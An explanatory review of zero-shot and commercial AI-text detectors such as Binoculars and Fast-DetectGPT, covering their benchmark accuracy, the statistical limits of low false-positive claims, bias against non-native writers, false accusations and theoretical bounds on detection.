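The main test used three datasets from *Ghostbuster* (Verma, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023), built to train and test that paper's own detector. The human texts were Reuters news articles, stories from Reddit and student essays. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) wrote its versions from a matching headline or prompt. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

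| Detector | News | Stories | Student essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94.9% | 93.5% | 97.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-J and GPT-Neo-2.7B) | 96.6% | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| Ghostbuster (trained on other subjects) | 91.1% | 90.0% | 86.9% |
| GPTZero | 99.1% | 50.5% | 64.7% |
| DetectGPT (Llama-2-13B) | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.0% |

Binoculars is the only detector above 93% on all three collections, though GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT both beat it on news. Perplexity alone detected about 65% of the machine-written news, so dividing by the expected surprise adds about 30 percentage points.

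Hans and colleagues deserve credit for reporting results at a low false positive rate, when most earlier papers gave only averages over all thresholds. This matters in their own data, where GPTZero's F-measure on stories was 0.975, close to the 0.985 for Binoculars, but GPTZero caught barely half of the machine texts at the low false positive rate.

### Can the data support 0.01%?

The Binoculars paper plots scores for 2,500 human news articles. A false positive rate of 0.01% would be a quarter of an article, so a detector can meet that target only by flagging none of them. The 94.9% is in effect the share of ChatGPT articles that scored lower than the lowest-scoring human article.

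Flagging none of 2,500 texts is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any true error rate up to about 0.12%, so it does not show that the rate is 0.01%. At a rate of 0.12%, which is 12 times as high, a sample of this size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

The other two collections are probably smaller. Verma and colleagues list 1,000 human documents for each of the three subjects, including news, so the 2,500 may come from a larger selection of the same Reuters archive.

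| Human texts, none flagged | 0.01% of them | Highest compatible rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 texts | 0.30% |
| 2,500 | 0.25 texts | 0.12% |
| 30,000 | 3 texts | 0.01% |

The detector would have to classify about 30,000 human texts without error to support the claim. For a university that checks 10,000 honest essays, a false positive rate of 0.01% means one false accusation, and 0.30% means 30.

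Hans and colleagues describe 0.01% as the lowest false positive rate they could evaluate with sufficient statistical significance. They report standard errors below half a percentage point for the detection rates, which they calculated by repeatedly drawing a third of the texts. These errors measure how much the detection rate varies within the collection, but not how often a new human text would score lower than every human text already there. Because the detection rates depend on one extreme text, small gaps in the table, such as the 1.7 points between Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on news, should be given little weight.

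### Where the threshold came from

The researchers measured those detection rates at a chosen false positive rate by setting a separate cut-off for each collection from its own human texts, instead of using the 0.901 threshold. Someone who runs Binoculars on an essay can't do that and has to rely on a fixed cut-off.

Hans and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.901 by maximising accuracy on labelled reference texts, half of them human and half machine-written. These included the training portions of the three ChatGPT collections, and continuations that Llama-2 and Falcon-7B, one of the two scoring models, generated from news and biomedical texts. For the F-measures on ChatGPT text, they tuned the threshold only on the reference texts from outside the ChatGPT collections.

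Binoculars is therefore "zero-shot" only in the narrow sense that its score wasn't trained on examples from the source model. Labelled examples were still used to set the threshold, though fitting one number takes much less than fitting the millions in a trained classifier. But maximising accuracy on a balanced set gives false accusations and missed machine texts equal weight, so there is no reason to expect a threshold of 0.901 to produce a false positive rate anywhere near 0.01%.

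### The authors' stress tests

Commercial detectors had wrongly flagged many essays by non-native writers of English, so Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners ask for help with their academic writing. It classified 99.67% of them correctly, and correcting the grammar did not change the figure. This is a good result, but because humans wrote all the essays, it implies a false positive rate of 0.33%, which is 33 times the 0.01% in the headline claim, at a threshold people might use in practice.

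Binoculars' detection rate varied among newer source models. It detected 92% of the GPT-3 replies and 89.57% of the GPT-4 replies in Open Orca, a public collection of instructions with replies from OpenAI's models. In March 2024, the researchers sent a random sample of the same kind of instructions to then-current commercial models. Binoculars detected 125 of 129 replies from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro but only 54 of 129 (42%) from GPT-4.

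A drop from 90% to 42% is far too large to be chance, even with 129 texts. The paper reports the drop in an appendix without explaining it. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 after the Open Orca replies were collected, or the new replies may have been shorter. In either case, the result weakens the paper's suggestion that one detector can spot many models because the models have similar designs and training data.

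Requests for an unusual style had little effect on detection. Hans and colleagues told Llama-2-13B-chat to write like the astronomer Carl Sagan, to avoid robotic wording, or to write like a pirate. The pirate voice hurt detection the most, but it raised the share of missed texts by only 1%.

Binoculars worked less well in languages other than English. In Arabic, Bulgarian, Russian and Urdu, it seldom flagged human writing but missed much of the text written by ChatGPT. The researchers blame the Falcon models, which write these languages poorly. They expect a stronger multilingual pair to do better but did not test one. They also did not test source code or deliberate attempts to evade detection.

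### Famous texts and the "machine-text detector"

Language models can memorise passages that occur many times in their training data. Hans and colleagues scored 11 well-known texts, and Binoculars flagged three: the US Constitution, Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and a passage from the television series *Cosmos*. These are four of the 11:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
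|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" (Bob Dylan) | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| "To Fall in Love with You" (Dylan, unreleased) | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 |

The two songs show how much the division helps. The famous one is about a third as surprising as the obscure one, but its expected surprise is also lower, and both pass as human. Hans and colleagues call both verdicts confident, but one score is 0.92, barely above the threshold of 0.901.

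Division can't fully protect a memorised text. Suppose both models give a 90% probability to the correct next word at every position. Each word then carries 0.15 bits of surprise. The expected surprise is at least 0.47 bits, because it includes the 10% chance of some other, much more surprising word. The ratio is at most 0.32, deep in machine territory. A text that takes the model's first choice every time will look machine-made, whoever wrote it. (The *Cosmos* passage is a less obvious case. Its log-perplexity was 2.39, higher than the capybara paragraph's, so the models had probably not learned it by heart.)

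Hans and colleagues argue that such results are consistent with what the score measures. They call Binoculars a "machine-text detector", meaning that it estimates how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced the text. A model could easily produce the Constitution. A high score shows only that a text is unlike a language model's usual output. When they fed in random sequences of tokens, the scores averaged about 1.35, well inside the range classified as human, although no person would write such sequences.

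Whether flagging the Constitution counts as an error depends on what the detector is used for. Hans and colleagues suggest that it could be welcome in a plagiarism check but harmful when removing machine text from training data. This distinction is little help to a teacher who wants to know whether a student wrote an essay, because a student who happens to write what a model would have written gets the same score as one who used the model.

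## How the detectors did in later tests on other models, subjects and writers

Later tests by other researchers have often found much lower accuracy than the original papers reported, especially on recent models, Chinese text and human drafts reworked by a model. The detectors still do well on English text from the chat models of 2022 to 2024. Most of the 2026 tests cover log-rank (the average logarithm of the tokens' ranks, and the automatic method closest to GLTR), Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, but not DetectGPT.

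### Chinese text from 2026 models

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *C-HAT-Bench*, tested detectors on Chinese text from six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took 5,000 human texts, from court cases to literature, and had the models produce over 240,000 variants. Some continue the first 30 tokens of a human text, some follow a topic or a detailed outline, and others rewrite the whole text. The table gives AUROCs.

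| Detector | Continuation | From a topic | From an outline | Light rewriting | Deep rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0.746 | 0.762 | 0.688 | 0.623 | 0.616 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.725 | 0.727 | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.525 |
| Binoculars | 0.874 | 0.867 | 0.752 | 0.626 | 0.648 |
| SpecDetect | 0.895 | 0.906 | 0.842 | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| BLOOMZ-3B (trained) | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.771 | 0.668 | 0.634 |
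| ReMoDetect (trained) | 0.833 | 0.879 | 0.807 | 0.730 | 0.800 |

SpecDetect is a newer zero-shot method that treats the sequence of log probabilities as a signal and measures how strongly it fluctuates. It beats Binoculars in every column. Fast-DetectGPT does worse than plain log-rank throughout and performs close to chance on deeply rewritten text. The trained BLOOMZ-3B classifier is nearly perfect when a model writes from a topic alone, but it loses most of that advantage when the model has an outline or a human draft.

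The drop from topic to outline is what we would expect from the capybara problem, since a longer prompt means the detector is missing more context. In *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024), every zero-shot detector tested gained at least 0.1 in AUC when given the prompt. But the outlines in C-HAT-Bench came from the human texts, so they may also have made the output more like human writing.

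Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught few machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Both were 51.5% accurate when a model had written only the last 15 to 35% of a text. If half the test texts were human, they caught about 4% of the partly machine-written ones. Fast-DetectGPT was 50.9% accurate on texts that a model wrote in full from a detailed outline and a sample of similar human writing, so on the same assumption it caught about 3% of them.

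Some of this loss comes from the language. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, ran Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on news articles that GPT-3.5 had written in 18 languages. Binoculars missed 0.3% of the English articles, 24% of the Spanish, 51% of the Chinese and all of the Russian. Fast-DetectGPT missed 2%, 28%, 68% and 38%, in the same order. Neither detector flagged many human-written articles. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so poor results on Chinese text don't by themselves show that newer models are harder to detect.

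### Reasoning models and newer scores

A comparison of several source models in one language gives better evidence on that. Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *C-ReD*, had nine models write Chinese film reviews, exam essays, answers to questions, news and academic prose from realistic prompts. These are the AUROCs for three of the models, averaged over the five subjects:

| Detector | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
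|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| DNA-DetectLLM | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| LAPD | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| ReMoDetect (trained) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on C-ReD | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

DNA-DetectLLM is a zero-shot method that constructs an ideal machine-written version of a text and measures how much "repair" the text needs to match it. This benchmark doesn't include Binoculars, but DNA-DetectLLM is a reasonable substitute because it runs on the same pair of Falcon models. LAPD looks for statistical traces of the training that turns a language model into an assistant. It does much better than the other zero-shot methods, but four of its authors also worked on C-ReD, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

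Fast-DetectGPT is excellent at detecting text from GPT-4o but worse than guessing on text from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and tends to rate R1's text as more human than human writing. Qing and colleagues attribute this to the chain of thought R1 produces before it answers, which they think makes its text more coherent. This is plausible for the exam essays, where Fast-DetectGPT scores 0.96 on DeepSeek-V3 and 0.38 on R1. It is less convincing for news, where Fast-DetectGPT scores only 0.55 on V3, which wrote without a chain of thought. The surrogate model could also be part of the problem, since Log-rank and Fast-DetectGPT both used GPT-J, an old and mainly English model.

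The last row is the most informative one. OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifier was no better than chance on this benchmark until Qing and colleagues fine-tuned it on text from seven of the nine models. It then did well on all of them, including the two it had not seen, with AUROCs on news of 0.99 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.95 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So R1's writing does differ from human writing in ways a detector can learn, and the zero-shot scores miss them. (The human news dates from 2005 to 2011, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell old news from new.)

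### English text

The standard collection for English is RAID, a 2024 benchmark by Liam Dugan and colleagues. It covers 11 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and eight kinds of writing, with several sampling settings. Dugan's team found that detectors were easily misled by a change of sampling method or by a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. This fits the perplexity figures for GPT-2 and Llama, since both changes can make machine text more surprising.

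La Cava and Tagarelli report low error rates on RAID. Binoculars missed 1.7% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human ones, while Fast-DetectGPT missed 4.4% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. Their own method, which shuffles a text's sentences and measures the change in perplexity, missed 3.1% and wrongly flagged 0.1%. However, they list separate settings for the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms, so a user may not get both figures at once.

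The averages combine subjects with different error rates. Binoculars flagged 2.1% of human-written reviews but no human-written news articles or recipes. Fast-DetectGPT missed 0.9% of machine-written texts about books and 13.4% of machine-written poems. A threshold set on one kind of writing may therefore give different error rates on another.

These results are also hard to reconcile with *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), where Binoculars scores 1.000 on ChatGPT's text but 0.430 on text from MPT, an open model. Whether 0.430 is a detection rate or an AUROC, Binoculars can't have caught much more than 43% of MPT's texts at a low false positive rate. If it missed the other 57% but caught every text from the other ten models, its average miss rate would be about 5%, three times the figure in La Cava and Tagarelli. The two tests may have used texts generated with different sampling settings.

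The worst results come from scientific writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested detectors on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 versions of language models. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 5,000 human abstracts. The median detection rate was 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT and 2.5% for Binoculars. Two trained detectors, OpenAI's and RADAR, caught 0.1% and 0.5%, so they flagged the rewritten abstracts less often than the human ones.

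A rewritten abstract is harder to detect than a text that a model wrote from scratch, because it keeps its author's content and often much of the wording. Access to the source model also makes a large difference. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT used the source model's probabilities and detected 69 to 79% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%, depending on the dataset, and 85 to 95% at a rate of 5%. Paraphrasing machine text lowers the accuracy of both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars.

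### Are chat models easier to catch?

Fast-DetectGPT had a higher AUROC on ChatGPT (0.9615) than on GPT-3 (0.8704). GPT-3 is a base model, trained only to predict text, while ChatGPT was also trained to follow instructions and give the kind of reply that people prefer. Bao and colleagues suggest that this extra training pushes a model towards high-probability tokens.

The toy model from the first section, whose own samples average 1.75 bits of surprise, shows how this could work. Suppose that tuning changes its probabilities from 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to 3/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. If the tuned model writes by pure sampling and the original model scores the result, the average surprise is

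¾×1 + ⅛×2 + 1/16×3 + 1/16×3 = 1.375 bits

Tuning a model has much the same effect as lowering its sampling temperature, so its text looks machine-made even without a lower temperature or a cutoff that excludes the least likely tokens.

LAPD and ReMoDetect build on a related idea. ReMoDetect starts from a reward model, which is trained to predict which replies people will prefer. Both detectors did well on C-ReD, which supports the view that tuning leaves detectable signs in a model's text.

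But Bao and colleagues prompted GPT-3 and ChatGPT differently, which could explain part of the gap between their scores. They asked GPT-3 to continue the first 30 tokens of a human text, while they told ChatGPT to act as a professional writer and set its temperature to 0.8. The score for GPT-4, which is also a tuned model, was 0.9061, less than halfway from GPT-3's to ChatGPT's.

Results on other models give mixed support to the theory that tuning makes a model's text easier to detect. The RAID scores in *Attacking Only Half the Data* fit the theory for Binoculars, which detected ChatGPT most easily and MPT least easily. But log probability and log-rank detected GPT-2, a base model, most easily. DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest counterexample. It is heavily tuned, but Fast-DetectGPT can't detect it at all in Chinese. Tuning probably made the chat models of 2022 to 2024 easier to catch, but it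 doesn't have that effect for every model or every detector.

### Commercial detectors and other readers

Bao and colleagues compared Fast-DetectGPT with GPTZero in 2023, using 150 machine texts per subject.

| AUROC | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.870 | 0.962 | 0.906 |
| GPTZero | 0.504 | 0.935 | 0.885 |

GPTZero was slightly better on news articles written by ChatGPT (0.995 against 0.991) but clearly worse on its stories (0.929 against 0.992). Commercial detectors and the models whose text they have to detect have changed a great deal since then.

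A newer alternative to these detectors is to ask a frontier language model whether a machine wrote the text. Until recently this worked badly. When Qing and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify film reviews without showing it examples, it caught 0.17% of those written by Qwen2.5, but about 90% when given three pairs of examples. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that, on a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 94%.

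GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon reached 98 to 99% on the cases in a larger set that could be compared with the commercial detector Pangram 4.1, which reached 98%. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* also reports false positive rates near zero for the language models. These figures are far better than any Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars has achieved on recent models, but they come from different texts. Few tests compare either detector with a current commercial product or expert human readers, and few use English text from the newest frontier models.

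### False accusations

The best-known evidence of bias is *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, a 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They ran seven publicly available detectors on 91 essays by learners of English. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as machine-written. One likely reason is that people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, which gives their text low perplexity.

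The paper appeared in April 2023, before Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars existed, so it is not evidence about either. Bao and colleagues accept that Fast-DetectGPT could have the same bias, and they recommend scoring models trained on more varied writing. Binoculars passed its developers' own test on learners' essays, but a single test on essays from one website is not enough to rule out the bias.

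Even an unbiased detector leads to some false accusations, and they make up a larger share of all accusations when machine text is rarer. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them machine-written, with a detector that catches 90% of machine text and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 machine-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones, so one accusation in 11 is false. If only 200 of the essays are machine-written, it flags 180 of those and 98 human-written ones, so more than a third of the accusations are false.

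That example assumes a detection rate from the favourable tests. At Fast-DetectGPT's 4.3% detection rate on rewritten abstracts, the university would catch 43 of the 1,000 machine essays and still accuse 90 honest students, so about two-thirds of its accusations would be false.

### Is there a limit in principle?

*Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, a 2023 paper by Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues, gives an upper bound on the accuracy of any detector:

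AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text, the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text from any one set. It is 0 if both produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The bound follows from the definition because the texts a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The curve of true positive rate against false positive rate therefore can't rise above the false positive rate plus TV, or above 1, and the area under that ceiling is the right-hand side of the formula. If TV is 0.5, the AUROC can't exceed 0.875, and at a false positive rate of 1% no detector can catch more than 51% of machine texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people, and that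 reliable detection will become impossible.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that TV grows with the amount of text. Suppose people choose a common word over a rare one 50% of the time and a machine does 60% of the time. On one choice, TV is 0.1 and the best possible AUROC is 0.55. If each choice is independent, counting the common words gives an AUROC of about 0.92 after 100 choices and 0.998 after 400, so any difference between the two sources is detectable with enough text.

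Both results are correct, but they apply under different conditions. The bound applies to a text of a given length, and a teacher can't ask for an essay 50 times as long. The reply requires many nearly independent samples, while the words of a single essay depend heavily on one another. It also assumes a detector built with knowledge of how human and machine text differ.

The failures in recent tests have little to do with the bound. On DeepSeek-R1's Chinese news, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.41, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier had 0.98. By the formula, an AUROC of 0.98 requires a TV of at least 0.8, so the human and machine texts there still differ greatly.
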